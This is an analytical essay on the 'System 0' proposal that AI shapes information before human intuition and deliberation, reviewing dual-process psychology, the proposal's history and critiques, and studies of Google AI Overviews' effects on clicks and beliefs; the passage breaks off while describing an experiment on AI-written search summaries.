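# System 0: whether AI that comes before intuition and deliberation changes how people reason and decide

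## Fast and slow thinking, and handing mental work to tools

Dual-process theories divide human thinking into two kinds. System 1 is fast, automatic and intuitive, and takes little effort. System 2 is slow, effortful and deliberate, and can check or override an intuition. The System 0 proposal takes its name and its model of the mind from these theories, and adds a layer of AI tools that shapes information before either kind of thinking begins. Psychologists have argued over the two-system model for decades, and some of the people who developed it now avoid the word "system".

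The contrast between intuition and reflection is ancient. *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition* (Evans and Stanovich, 2013) traces its modern form to work on reasoning in the 1970s and 1980s. In 2004 Keith Stanovich listed 23 theories that drew some version of this contrast. He had introduced the labels "System 1" and "System 2" in 1999 to avoid favouring any one theory. He and Richard West used them again in 2000, and Daniel Kahneman's *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011) brought them to the general public.

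*Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) illustrates the difference between fast and slow thinking with two examples. Even a tired or distracted student instantly recognises the maths teacher who walks into the classroom. Finding the square root of 19,163 to two decimal places without a calculator takes concentration and a method learned earlier. Practice can turn a slow task into a fast one. *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (Booch, Fabiano and colleagues, 2020), which applies Kahneman's scheme to the design of machines, gives reading as an example, since people learn it with effort and later do it with hardly any.

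### Intuition first, deliberation if something prompts it

In most versions of the theory, including Kahneman's, intuition first supplies a default answer, which stands unless deliberation intervenes. Evans and Stanovich call such theories default-interventionist.

This order arises because people's capacity to deliberate is limited. Deliberation draws on working memory, the small store in which people hold and manipulate information while they think, and working memory can support very few demanding tasks at once. People therefore often save effort by swapping a hard question for an easier one, as when a parent judges a risk to a child by how vividly it comes to mind instead of by how likely it is.

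People are more likely to stop and think when a problem is difficult or new, or when they have a reason to care about the answer. They also differ in how inclined they are to check a first thought and in how well they reason once they try. The psychologist Valerie Thompson calls the sense that a first answer is correct the "feeling of rightness". People who feel it strongly spend less time rethinking their answer and change it less often. According to Evans and Stanovich, this holds even on tasks where confidence has no relation to accuracy, so a person can be wrong, feel right and never begin to deliberate. Someone who does begin still has to hold back the first answer and find a better one.

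Steven Sloman proposed a different arrangement in 1996, in which both kinds of thinking run from the start and compete. Evans and Stanovich object that the fast process would have to wait for the slow one before people could resolve a conflict between the two, and that keeping working memory busy all the time would be impractical.

### The bat and the ball

The standard demonstration is a puzzle. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, and the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball. What is the price of the ball?

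Most people think of 10 cents. Kahneman and Frederick, in a remark that the essay *The Bat and Ball Problem Revisited* (2018) quotes, put this down to the way $1.10 separates naturally into $1 and 10 cents. But if the ball costs 10 cents, the bat costs $1.10, and together they cost $1.20. Write *b* for the price of the ball in dollars. The bat then costs *b* + 1.00, and the total gives:

*b* + (*b* + 1.00) = 1.10, so 2*b* = 0.10 and *b* = 0.05.

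The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05. The arithmetic is easy, and Frederick points out that catching the error amounts to solving the problem, because nearly everyone who does not answer 10 cents answers 5 cents.

Frederick added two more puzzles of the same type to make the Cognitive Reflection Test, which is scored out of three. If 5 machines take 5 minutes to make 5 widgets, how long would 100 machines take to make 100 widgets? The tempting answer is 100 minutes, but the right answer is 5. If a patch of lily pads doubles in size every day and covers a lake on day 48, on which day did it cover half the lake? The tempting answer is day 24, but the right answer is day 47. Frederick gave the test to 3,428 people, most of them students at American universities. Of these, 33 per cent got no answers right and 17 per cent got all three. Even at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, slightly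 under half got all three right, compared with 5 per cent at the University of Toledo.

He had good evidence that the wrong answer comes first even to many people who end up right. People often crossed out 10 cents next to 5 cents in the margins of their answer sheets, but never the reverse. Those who answered 10 cents guessed that 92 per cent of others would solve the problem, while those who answered 5 cents guessed 62 per cent, presumably because the wrong answer had tempted them too. People also do far better on a version where the total doesn't split so easily, in which a banana and a bagel together cost 37 cents and the banana costs 13 cents more than the bagel.

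The test roughly measures whether a person holds back a tempting answer long enough to check it. Weak numeracy also lowers the score, because the items need some arithmetic. The scores relate to choices outside the puzzles. When offered a hypothetical choice between $3,400 this month and $3,800 next month, 60 per cent of people with full marks chose to wait, compared with 35 per cent of those who scored zero.

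Later work showed that people can fail reasoning puzzles even when they stop to think. Meyer and Frederick (2023), in *The Formation and Revision of Intuitions*, reported 59 studies with 72,310 participants, mostly on the bat-and-ball problem, in which they tried to make people reflect. Participants often kept the wrong answer after reflecting, and many did so even when the researchers showed them simple arithmetic that contradicted it. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that someone did not deliberate, which matters for experiments that give people such puzzles along with an AI's advice.

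### Do the features come in two bundles?

Textbook accounts describe System 1 as fast, unconscious, automatic, associative and prone to error, and System 2 as the opposite in each respect. Gideon Keren and Yaacov Schul argued in 2009 that two-system theories lack conceptual clarity and rest on questionable methods and too little evidence. In particular, they doubted that the features assigned to each system consistently occur together. Arie Kruglanski and Gerd Gigerenzer pointed out in 2011 that six yes-or-no contrasts allow 2⁶ = 64 combinations, of which only two should occur if the features really do align into two systems.

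Melnikoff and Bargh (2018), in *The Mythical Number Two*, made the same criticism, focusing on four features of a mental process: whether it is conscious, efficient (requiring little attention), intentional and controllable. They argued that researchers had never shown that these features correlate, and that there are good reasons to think they do not. A practised typist, for example, types intentionally and can stop at will, as in System 2 thinking, but gives almost no attention to the fingers, as in System 1. The four features did not include speed, which is what most people have in mind when they talk about fast and slow thinking.

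Evans and Stanovich had already conceded much of this. They replied by separating the features that define each kind of thinking from those that tend to accompany it. They also went back to the older names Type 1 and Type 2 processing, which describe kinds of process without specifying how many systems produce them.

| | Type 1 (intuitive) | Type 2 (reflective) |
|---|---|---|
| Defining features | Autonomous: runs once something triggers it, without working memory | Needs working memory; allows people to reason about suppositions |
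| Typical correlates | Fast, unconscious, associative, independent of cognitive ability | Slow, conscious, rule-based, related to cognitive ability |

The second defining feature of Type 2 thinking is cognitive decoupling, the ability to keep a supposition separate from one's beliefs. It lets a person ask what would follow if something were true without coming to believe it. The definition still holds if a feature in the lower row is absent in a particular case.

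The best evidence for two kinds of thinking comes from experiments in which logic and belief conflict. For example, the argument "No addictive things are inexpensive; some cigarettes are inexpensive; therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes" has a true conclusion that does not follow from its premises. In experiments by Evans and colleagues in 1983, 71 per cent of participants accepted arguments of this sort as valid, while only 10 per cent accepted equally invalid arguments with unbelievable conclusions. Other researchers then hurried people or made them hold something in memory while they reasoned. People's logic got worse and belief influenced their answers more. This is what one would expect if the pressure had disabled one process and left the other working. If it had only made the task harder, people should have guessed more.

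In *The Insidious Number Two* (2018), Melnikoff and Bargh still objected that a theory predicts nothing if its one defining feature correlates with nothing else. They also collected passages in which their opponents, after disowning the bundles of features, kept describing Type 1 processing as fast and undemanding. The first objection does not apply to the position Evans and Stanovich took in 2013, which did predict correlations and specified when they should vanish. For example, the link with cognitive ability largely disappears when a logic puzzle has realistic content that cues the right answer. The second objection is sound. Evans and Stanovich, with three colleagues, had called the question of whether the features correlate largely irrelevant to current work, but it is relevant if the theory gets its predictions from those correlations.

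The surviving definition also has problems. Conway-Smith and West (2023), in *System-1 and System-2 realized within the Common Model of Cognition*, compared the two systems with a general blueprint for computer models of human thinking. In that blueprint, even routine, automatic responses depend on the contents of working memory, so effort is a matter of degree. This applies to a family of models, and a defender could answer that reading from working memory takes less effort than manipulating its contents. Still, the definition relies heavily on "working memory", a term that researchers use in different ways.

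### Correct intuitions

Even careful dual-process theorists assumed that people can reach the right answer to puzzles like the bat and ball only by deliberating. In *Advancing theorizing about fast-and-slow thinking* (2023), the Paris psychologist Wim De Neys calls this assumption exclusivity and finds little support for it.

In the most direct test, people answer the same problem twice. They first answer as fast as they can, against a deadline and often while memorising something else, so that they have little chance to deliberate. They then answer again with as much time as they like. People who finish with the right answer typically started with it, whereas the standard account predicts that they would start with the wrong one and correct it. In one of the largest studies of reasoning errors, Lawson, Larrick and Soll (2020) found that restricting deliberation across many classic tasks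 cut accuracy from 62 to 52 per cent, a real loss that still left most of the correct answers in place.

People who give the wrong answer also seem to register some of the conflict between intuition and logic. They are slower and less confident on puzzles where the two disagree than on matched puzzles where they agree, even when experimenters give them little chance to deliberate. De Neys attributes this to practice. Adults used fractions and ratios for years at school, so what once took effort now comes to mind automatically, though more strongly for some people than for others.

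Experiments of this kind cannot conclusively rule out deliberation, because participants may deliberate briefly before the deadline. De Neys accepts that the theory doesn't specify how many seconds or how much mental load marks the end of intuition. Feiman (2023) raises a different objection in *Conflict Paradigms Cannot Reveal Competence*, arguing that observing one process interfere with another reveals little about how the second works on its own.

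De Neys also has an argument that needs no data. If deliberation starts when intuition conflicts with the deliberate answer, the person must already have deliberated in order to notice the conflict. Some theorists gave the job of noticing to a "System 3" inside the head (unrelated to the later use of that name for AI), but the same circle returns, because the monitor has nothing to compare until the deliberate answer exists. De Neys's way out is to let the conflict arise between two intuitions. Each has a strength between 0 and 1, and the person's uncertainty is:

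U = 1 − |I₁ − I₂|

Deliberation begins when U rises above a threshold and ends when it drops back below. Suppose "10 cents" has strength 0.9 and "5 cents" has 0.3. Then U is 0.4, and with a threshold of 0.6 the person answers 10 cents, perhaps feeling slightly uneasy. If the strengths are instead 0.7 and 0.6, U is 0.9 and the person deliberates. If nothing comes to mind, U is 1. Deliberating changes the strengths, but not always for the better, because people also use it to find reasons for the answer they already favour.

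The numbers are only illustrative, and De Neys offers the formula as one possible way to express the idea. Under this formula, anything that strengthens only the leading intuition, including information from outside the person, widens the gap, lowers U and makes deliberation less likely, whether the intuition is right or wrong.

### What "system" can still mean

"System 1" is a label for many processes rather than a single system. It covers face recognition, emotional reactions, learned habits and highly practised skills, which may have nothing in common except that they run without supervision. Stanovich came to prefer the plural term "the autonomous set of systems". System 1 and System 2 also don't correspond to two regions of the brain. Booch and colleagues defensibly call them "metaphors and short-hands" for two broad classes of information processing. In the same paper, they claim that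 about 95 per cent of decisions rely on System 1, but they give no source, and nobody could count these decisions without an agreed boundary between the two systems.

Whether the two classes differ in kind or only in degree remains open. *Only One?* (2013), a commentary on Evans and Stanovich, argued that their model ends up close to the single-process account they reject. De Neys went further in *On Dual- and Single-Process Models of Thinking*, arguing that no good evidence decides the matter and that psychologists would have no use for the answer. He seems right, at least for experiments on AI. An experimenter can vary how much time people have, what they see first and how hard they must work, and measure the effects, without settling how many kinds of process are involved. But the case for Systems 1 and 2 doesn't support adding a System 0 or a System 3. Proponents of a new system have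 to define it and show that something fits the definition.

Neither fast nor slow thinking is inherently better. Intuition works well in what Evans and Stanovich call a benign environment, where cues are familiar and useful and nobody is trying to exploit people's reliance on them. It works badly in a hostile one. An environment can turn hostile when others learn which cues trigger quick responses and arrange them to their own advantage, as advertisers do and as supermarkets do with their floor plans. The quality of a quick judgement thus depends partly on who arranged the information beforehand.

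### Offloading and anchoring

Cognitive offloading is the use of an outside aid to reduce the mental effort a task takes. In a 2016 review of the research, Evan Risko and Sam Gilbert define it as physical action that changes a task's mental demands. One of their everyday examples is setting a phone reminder for an appointment. The person then only has to notice the alert, not keep the appointment in mind. Using a calculator to find the square root of 19,163 similarly spares a person the mental arithmetic. Some philosophers go further and count such aids as literal parts of the mind, but the definition of offloading does not require that.

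People decide whether to offload mental work partly based on what they believe about their own abilities, and Risko and Gilbert stress that these beliefs can be wrong. Someone who underrates their memory may write down what they would have remembered anyway. Offloading also changes where errors come from. A person who relies on a reminder will miss the appointment if they typed in the wrong day, however good their memory is.

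Anchoring is the pull of a first piece of information on later judgements. A buyer who sees a used car advertised at $9,000 will tend to estimate a higher value for it than a buyer who sees the same car at $6,000, even if both know that sellers can ask any price they like. Irrelevant information can have the same effect. In a demonstration that Amos Tversky and Kahneman published in 1974, participants watched a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65, then estimated what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median estimate was 25 per cent among those who saw 10 and 45 per cent among those who saw 65.

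People usually choose to offload mental work to save effort, whereas nobody chooses an anchor and it saves no work. A chatbot's answer can be both a way to offload and an anchor, because it spares a person the calculation and is also the first figure they see.

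## What the System 0 proposal says

Five researchers introduced System 0 to psychologists in 2024 in a two-page article in *Nature Human Behaviour*. One of them, the psychologist Giuseppe Riva, told the computing magazine *Communications of the ACM* that he started thinking about it while looking for dinner in Los Angeles. He and a colleague both opened Google Maps, which showed them very different restaurants because it had adapted to what each of them had done before. Each could choose quickly or carefully, but only from the restaurants the app had shown them.

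### Lawrence's System Zero

A similar idea with almost the same name is at least eight years older. Neil Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher then at the University of Sheffield, used the term "System Zero" in a talk, *What Kind of AI have we Created?* (2016), and developed it in *Living Together* (2017). His argument starts from a ratio:

embodiment factor = computing power ÷ communication bandwidth

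By one estimate, simulating a human brain would take about 10¹⁸ operations per second, but a person can talk or read at only about 100 bits per second, a ratio of roughly 10¹⁶. For a desktop computer that performs 10¹⁰ operations and sends 10⁹ bits per second, the ratio is about 10. These figures are very rough, but the difference is enormous. People can express almost nothing of what goes on in their heads, so their motives stay largely private. Lawrence thinks their freedom of action depends on this privacy.

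Software that records what people see and what they do next gets round that privacy. With enough data, it can predict behaviour without understanding anyone's motives. Companies also run tests on millions of users to find out what makes them click or buy, and their systems then supply more of it. Lawrence borrows the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's picture of the conscious mind as a rider on an elephant, which represents System 1. System Zero lies underneath the elephant and can change its direction while the rider still feels in control. People end up among friends who agree with them, reading fake news that confirms their prejudices, although nobody planned it. Lawrence wrote that such a system is "fully aligned with what we want, but not what we aspire to".

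He proposed teaching the public how closely privacy and freedom are connected, studying human biases so that designers can allow for them instead of exploiting them, and building machines that explain their decisions in terms people understand. He called his account "fairly dystopian". It relies on analogies and orders of magnitude, and he did not test it.

### From promise to warning

Massimo Chiriatti, a technology executive at Lenovo, put forward System 0 in a 2021 book whose Italian title means "Artificial Unconsciousness". In an essay also titled *Artificial unconsciousness*, he defines System 0 as any software that stands between people and reality and presents them with a particular version of it. The software learns from data and suggests decisions. Its output feeds System 1, which reacts at once, and System 2 takes over if the matter needs more thought. Chiriatti already worried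 that people do not really choose when a machine has narrowed their options beforehand. He also called System 0 a "third hemisphere" of the brain, located outside it. His definition is so broad that, read literally, it would include a spreadsheet.

In *The case for human–AI interaction as system 0 thinking*, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2024) narrowed the definition to data-driven AI that works across many devices and adapts to its user. They called it a "preprocessor and enhancer of information" and claimed it forms a distinct psychological system alongside Systems 1 and 2.

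The early publicity was mostly hopeful. SciTechDaily's *AI's Next Frontier* compared AI to an external drive that adds capacity to a computer. Riva told Communications of the ACM that AI agents could sift through more information than people have time for and get past the tricks companies use to push certain results. When the magazine's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think* compared his idea with Lawrence's, Riva said that Lawrence saw AI systems as "intrusive mediators that operate beneath our awareness", whereas his own team took a different view of what could develop. The magazine pointed out that a badly designed System 0 could still have many of the effects Lawrence feared.

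In the same interview in which he praised AI agents, Riva warned that advertisers might pay AI companies to steer users without telling them. *AI Is Changing the Way We Think* (Riva and Chiriatti, 2024) listed filter bubbles, lost skills and unclear responsibility for decisions as dangers. The proposal included such dangers from the start, and later papers devoted more and more of their space to them.

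In June 2025, Chiriatti, Ganapini and colleagues (2025), in *System 0*, described a paradox. AI can expand people's thinking and also constrain it, by amplifying bias and through sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Their answer was a set of seven design principles:

- **Enhanced Cognitive Scaffolding:** give support that makes users more independent over time.
- **Symbiotic Division of Cognitive Labor:** let people and AI each do what they do better.
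- **Dialectical Cognitive Enhancement:** have the AI challenge users, to counter sycophancy.
- **Agentic Transparency and Control:** let users understand and direct the AI's influence.
- **Expertise Democratization:** break down barriers between fields of specialist knowledge.
- **Social-Emotional Augmentation:** attend to the emotional side of mental work.
- **Duration-Optimized Integration:** manage how the relationship between user and AI changes over time.

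The paper's abstract calls these "evidence-based" but reports no test of any of them. Riva himself described an obstacle to the one about challenging users when he told Communications of the ACM that people usually abandon consumer products that demand mental effort, even if that effort would improve their decisions.

A month later, Riva (2025), in *Toward a New Science of AI as Cognitive Infrastructure*, compared AI to power grids and water systems, which people rarely notice until they break down. He now called System 0 a "systemic threat to democratic deliberation", arguing that people who each see a personalised selection of information have no common facts to argue from. He illustrated the danger with invented characters, including Sarah, who realises during a presentation that she has not completed a complex thought unaided for a long time.

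In *Before You Think* (June 2026), Ganapini, Chiriatti and colleagues describe "cognitive colonization", in which AI carries other people's goals into the user's mind. They argue that neither more vigilant users nor reformed platforms would be enough to deal with it. The idea is close to Lawrence's System Zero, though they do not cite him. They ran no experiment for the paper and rely on other researchers' studies for evidence. *Position* (2026) uses the idea of System 0 but still describes it as "a theoretical proposal awaiting direct empirical validation".

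### Three levels

Ganapini and colleagues give the most detailed definition of System 0 in their 2026 paper. They describe it at the computational, psychological and epistemic levels, the last of which concerns what people come to know. A video app that opens on a page of recommendations shows how the levels fit together.

Computationally, the app learns from what the viewer has watched to predict and influence what they will watch next. The authors call this anticipatory personalization. Psychologically, the viewer gets used to the page and stops thinking of it as a selection. The authors call this adaptive invisibility, meaning that the better a system fits into people's routines, the harder its influence is to detect. Epistemically, the page has already determined which videos deserve attention before the viewer looks for anything. The authors call this the automation of relevance judgment.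 A full System 0 has all three features at once.

Asking people whether the system influenced them can't establish adaptive invisibility, because a report of no influence could mean that the system blended in perfectly or that it had no effect. Researchers can find out which by randomly assigning people to see different selections and comparing what they decide.

One example in the System 0 proposal is a wearable device that tells its owner how they feel. Watches and rings from companies such as Apple, Fitbit and Oura measure heart rate and other signals, and may tell wearers, without being asked, that they are tired or stressed. People normally judge whether they are tired by attending to their own bodies. The proposal suggests that wearers might come to rely on the device instead, and eventually feel tired because it reports tiredness. Whether the device interprets a heart signal as "stress"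 would also depend on whose data the company used and what it wants to sell. If millions of people relied on such devices, they might all come to judge their own bodies by the same norms.

The authors rightly label this case speculative, since they have no measurements showing that wearers stop consulting their own sensations. Researchers could test this fairly easily by giving people false readings and seeing whether their reports of tiredness match the readings.

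### Where System 0 stops, and why it is called zero

Ganapini and colleagues say that not all AI is System 0. Integration comes in degrees, and existing products have the three features to different extents. Riva and Chiriatti opened their 2024 essay with a weather app, but an app that shows everyone in town the same forecast hardly qualifies, even if people check it every morning out of habit.

System 0 is spread across all the AI systems that one person uses, rather than being a particular device or program, and its extent varies with the person and the situation. When someone searches on Google, their System 0 includes only the information they can actually reach, given their skills, device and time, and not everything the algorithm computes. Two people with the same phone can therefore have different System 0s, and one person's can differ between a quiet day and a busy one. Proponents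 accept that this leaves System 0 without a well-defined boundary. That is a reasonable description of how people use software, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because its defenders can always reply to a negative result that the system in question was not integrated enough.

In 2024, Chiriatti and colleagues said they chose the "0" to stress the "foundational and pervasive role" of AI in modern thinking. It also marks their view that AI processes information without understanding it, and so is not a cognitive system in the way that Systems 1 and 2 are. Chiriatti bases this on John Searle's Chinese room thought experiment, in which a man who knows no Chinese sits in a room with instructions for matching Chinese symbols to one another. He sends out sensible answers to written questions, and people outside conclude that the room understands Chinese, though he understands none of it.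 Searle's argument is about meaning, so a machine that gives better answers does not refute it. The 2026 paper calls the view that AI lacks understanding reasonable but contested, and sets it aside. The rest of the proposal does not depend on this view, since a filter affects what people see whether or not it understands anything.

Other researchers number their systems differently. In *System 0/1/2/3* (2025), System 0 means bodily processes that come before thought, and System 3 means collective intelligence. Wharton Executive Education (2026) reports that Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School use "System 3" for AI itself. Tyler Brooke-Wilson, a philosopher at Yale, told Communications of the ACM that he would prefer a name like "System Beta" for the Milan group's idea, to make clear that the AI acts outside human cognition. His view conflicts with the group's central claim that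 the AI is not simply outside human cognition.

### Five claims in one

The argument for System 0 combines five claims that its authors do not list separately:

1. AI shapes the material of thought before a person starts thinking about it.
2. Whatever comes first affects both intuition and deliberation.
3. People take up the result without examining it.
4. The effect continues after people stop using the AI.
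5. AI is therefore a layer of the mind.

The claim that AI shapes material before people think about it is clearly true of recommendation pages and personalised maps. It is less clearly true of chatbots, because someone who types a question has already thought enough to decide what they want to know and how to ask it.

There are good reasons to expect AI output that comes first to affect both intuition and deliberation. An AI's answer can act as an anchor, and on De Neys's account it can keep deliberation from starting if it strengthens only the leading intuition. When people do deliberate, they can only weigh the options they know about. But experiments are needed to measure how large these effects are with real AI systems, and people who distrust a source may discount it or react against it.

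A driver who follows a navigation app's route "without examining it" may not check the route, may forget that it is a suggestion, or may come to feel that it was their own idea. Ganapini and colleagues say that users treat the app's route as simply the best way to go, and take this as a sign that the AI has become part of their thinking. But a driver who has found the app reliable for years has a good reason not to check it, so failing to check does not show that they have mistaken the app's judgement for their own.

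The authors cite two findings as evidence of lasting effects. Dahmani and Bohbot (2020) is cited for the claim that habitual users of satellite navigation are worse at finding their way without it. Vicente and Matute (2023) found that people who had worked with a biased AI repeated its bias once it was gone. Both results would matter in practice, but the second is awkward evidence for a layer of the mind. If a bias survives without the AI, it must be stored in the person's own memory or habits, as happens when people learn from a teacher or a book.

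To test for System 0, Riva suggests letting participants get used to AI that filters and ranks their information in the background, then removing or altering it and measuring how their performance, attention and strategies change. He thinks this would distinguish superficial use of a tool from deep integration. The test would certainly measure dependence, but people who are used to calculators also get slower at arithmetic without them, and Riva contrasts calculators with System 0 because people pick them up and put them down. A drop in performance would therefore be evidence of System 0 only alongside some sign that participants hadn't noticed the AI's influence, such as surprise at how much had changed.

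The claim about the mind does not follow from the other four, which are all about what AI causes. Something can affect a mind without being part of it, as bad weather does when it causes a bad mood. The proposal therefore needs a theory of what makes something part of a mind, and it takes one from the philosophy of the extended mind. Descriptions of where System 0 is located have also varied. In 2025, Riva called its "location outside the individual mind" the truly novel thing about it, and in 2026 he and his colleagues described it as a component of the user's cognitive architecture. Supporters of the extended mind can try to reconcile these descriptions by saying that the mind extends beyond the brain. A reader can reject that philosophy and still accept everything the proposal says about how AI influences people's decisions.

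### Three meanings of "before"

Much of the proposal's appeal comes from the word "before", which has at least three senses in the proposal. AI can come before thinking in time, as when an app ranks the news while its user is asleep. It can be a cause of thinking, so that changing what the AI does would change what the person decides. Or it can underlie thinking as part of the thinker, as working memory underlies deliberation.

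One of these can be true without the others. A ranking that someone scrolls past without reading is earlier in time but has no effect. A chatbot's second opinion can change the treatment even if it arrives after a doctor has made a diagnosis, so it is upstream of the decision without being earlier than the doctor's thinking. System 2 is part of the mind but usually comes after System 1.

Each sense needs different evidence. Researchers can test whether timing matters by showing some people the AI's answer before they form a judgement and others the same answer afterwards. They can test whether the AI has any influence by comparing people who see its output with people who see something else or nothing. Neither comparison would show that the AI is part of the thinker.

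Even the order in time is less clear than the name suggests, because people also influence the AI that influences them. An app personalises its selection by learning from its user's past clicks, which came from earlier intuitions and deliberations. Lawrence made this point in 2017, when he remarked that people steer System Zero through their own unguarded desires. Ganapini and colleagues also describe a loop, so calling the AI "0" reflects a choice about where to start counting.

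### What newspapers, search engines and assistants already did

Most of the first four claims seem to apply to newspapers as well. An editor decides what deserves attention before readers have asked anything. Readers often take the front page as simply the news of the day, though it may reflect the interests of owners and advertisers.

Riva anticipates this objection. He argues that the convergence and scale of AI's features are new, and does not insist that any single feature is. Older media selected content slowly and by fixed rules, and people used them occasionally, for particular purposes. News, shopping and social life also ran through separate channels. AI systems adjust themselves constantly and share data across those channels. Ganapini and colleagues add that AI, unlike a newspaper, also learns from each person it influences.

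| | Selects without a request | Adapts to the individual | Serves millions of people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper | Yes | No | Yes |
| Early search engine | No | Hardly | Yes |
| Personal assistant (human) | Yes | Yes | No |
| Personalised feed | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Chatbot | Usually not | To some extent | Yes |

The comparison supports Riva on feeds. A human assistant who screens letters and calls learns what the employer likes, and after some years the employer may hardly notice the screening. Few people have ever had such an assistant, but feeds now do something similar for huge numbers of people. Personalisation also makes the selection harder to notice. Newspaper readers could compare rival front pages at any newsstand, whereas Riva discovered that his map was personalised only because a colleague beside him had another phone. Chatbots fit the description less well. They usually wait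 for a question, so they are more like a search engine or an adviser than a front page.

A new combination may not justify a new psychological system, and an argument that Ganapini and colleagues make against Shaw and Nave also applies to their own proposal. People have always deferred to confident doctors and colleagues, they write, so if deferring to AI differs only in scale, speed or availability, it is "a difference in degree, not kind" and needs no new system. They think this objection doesn't apply to System 0 because human experts rarely filter a person's information all the time. But editors and assistants also filter information in advance, and feeds differ from them largely in scale, speed and availability.

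Julian Jara-Ettinger, a psychologist and computer scientist at Yale, suggested a different test to Communications of the ACM. He said that without System 2, people would have a fundamentally different kind of mind. He added that without notebooks and other ways of writing things down, human intelligence would be more limited and nobody could build a rocket. He asked whether people who do not use ChatGPT are so different from those who do. Defenders of System 0 can answer that it includes search engines, maps and feeds, so people who avoid ChatGPT may still have a System 0. They would still have to show that people who use none of these tools think differently, and don't just know different things.

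Jara-Ettinger also observed that people have feared for critical thinking with every new technology, but that "it hasn't quite happened". That is a reason for caution about sweeping predictions, but it doesn't show that AI is harmless, because earlier tools did not select and word information for each user. Elizabeth Churchill, who studies human-computer interaction at the Mohamed Bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, was more enthusiastic in the same article. She compared System 0 to bodily signals such as hunger and pain, which affect both quick reactions and careful decisions, sometimes usefully and sometimes badly. *Protecting and Promoting Human Agency in Education* (2026) describes an education workshop whose participants thought that System 0 could free people for more demanding reasoning, but could also leave them open to manipulation through developers' design choices.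 They added that even deciding whether to use AI requires reflection, which is difficult if the AI has already done its work before a person starts to think.

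## When AI selects, summarises or words what people see

When someone searches Google for advice on raw milk, Google picks a handful of pages out of millions and ranks them. For many searches, a language model then writes a single answer, called an AI Overview, which usually sits above the links. It includes claims from some pages and leaves out the rest, along with disagreements between sources. If the person later writes an email about raw milk, the email program may suggest the next few words, which makes that way of finishing the sentence easier than others. People can undo all of this by scrolling, opening the sources or typing something else, but that takes effort and some reason to think that something is missing.

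An AI Overview, like a chatbot's answer, appears only after someone has asked for something. Ganapini and colleagues, who offer Overviews as an instance of System 0, are therefore wrong to list them with content that people encounter "before any query". Google doesn't need a user's history to produce an Overview either. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) still got them when they sent tens of thousands of queries from fresh browser profiles with no history. Overviews can be used to test the narrower claim that AI influences people by choosing what they see first once they have asked.

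### What the summaries contain

How often people see an Overview depends heavily on how they search. Pew Research Center reported in *Google users are less likely to click on links* (2025) that 18 per cent of Google searches in March 2025 produced one. This rose from 8 per cent for searches of one or two words to 53 per cent for searches of ten words or more. A year later, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery found Overviews on 65 per cent of queries phrased as questions but on under 10 per cent of other queries. They suggest that less experienced searchers, who tend to type whole questions, may see more AI-written answers than experts. Google shows fewer Overviews on politically sensitive topics and does not publish its criteria.

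Their audit covered 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026. The websites that Overviews cited were on average more credible than those in the ordinary first-page results, but nearly 30 per cent of the cited sites did not appear on that first page. The summary therefore involves a second selection of sources, separate from the ranking below it. The researchers also split the Overviews into 98,020 claims and compared each with the pages cited for it. About 4 per cent conflicted with those pages, and another 7 per cent had no support in the text the researchers could retrieve. Claims that cited more credible sites were not much more faithful to their sources.

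This method finds claims that a summary shouldn't contain, but not claims that it left out, so an Overview could pass on every sentence and still give only one side of a dispute. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) assessed whether Overviews were grounded in their sources, accurate and complete for health questions, where completeness matters more. Even on the most favourable reading of its estimates, the Overviews fell short of what its authors consider acceptable for health information. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people trust an AI's answer more when it comes with citations.

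### Fewer people open the sources

People rarely open those citations. Pew Research Center analysed browsing data from 900 American adults who had agreed to let an app track them. They clicked a link inside an AI summary on 1 per cent of visits to pages that had one. They clicked an ordinary search result on 8 per cent of visits to pages with a summary, compared with 15 per cent of visits to pages without one. They also stopped browsing altogether more often when there was a summary, after 26 per cent of visits compared with 16 per cent.

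These figures do not show that the summaries caused the difference. Google shows summaries mostly for questions, and a person with a simple question may not need to click. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026) later reanalysed the same data in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, adjusting for the length and form of each query and for each person's habits. The difference remained, but they make no causal claim.

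Agarwal and Sen (2026) have since provided the missing evidence with an experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic*. They recruited 1,065 Americans, who installed a browser extension for two weeks in January and February 2026. For a randomly chosen group, the extension removed every AI Overview and moved the other results up to fill the space. On searches that triggered an Overview, people made an average of 0.38 clicks to outside websites per search when it was shown and 0.61 when it was removed. The Overviews therefore cut clicks by about 38 per cent, and they raised the share of searches without any such click from 54 to 72 per cent. On searches that triggered no Overview, the two groups behaved alike, as expected if the Overviews caused the difference. Agarwal and Sen later reported a reduction in clicks of 39.8 per cent.

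The effect came almost entirely from searches where the Overview was at the top of the page. Overviews lower down made no difference to clicks. But Google chose the positions, so the searches may have differed in other ways too. Removing a top Overview roughly doubled clicks on the first ordinary result, from 0.12 to 0.23 per search. People who lost the AI's selection mostly went back to relying on Google's ranking rather than surveying the web for themselves. Much of the new AI layer's apparent influence therefore replaces the influence of Google's ranking.

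People don't always lose something by not clicking a link. Someone who wants to know the boiling point of ethanol gains nothing by opening a website. In the same experiment, people who saw Overviews and people who did not reported being equally satisfied with their searches and finding information equally easily. This is evidence against the idea that Overviews save people a great deal of trouble. But satisfaction is a poor guide to accuracy, because someone who believes a wrong answer will be satisfied too.

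### Do summaries change what people believe?

Xu, Dash and colleagues (2025), in *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes*, ran the cleanest test of selection by itself. They showed 2,004 American adults a mock search page on raw milk, water fluoridation, artificial sweeteners or genetically modified food. Every page had the same twelve results for its topic in random order: four about benefits, four about harms and four neutral. Some participants also saw a summary of about 100 words. The researchers had told GPT-4o to write it from those twelve results and mention only the benefits or only the harms, so it contained nothing that wasn't already on the page.

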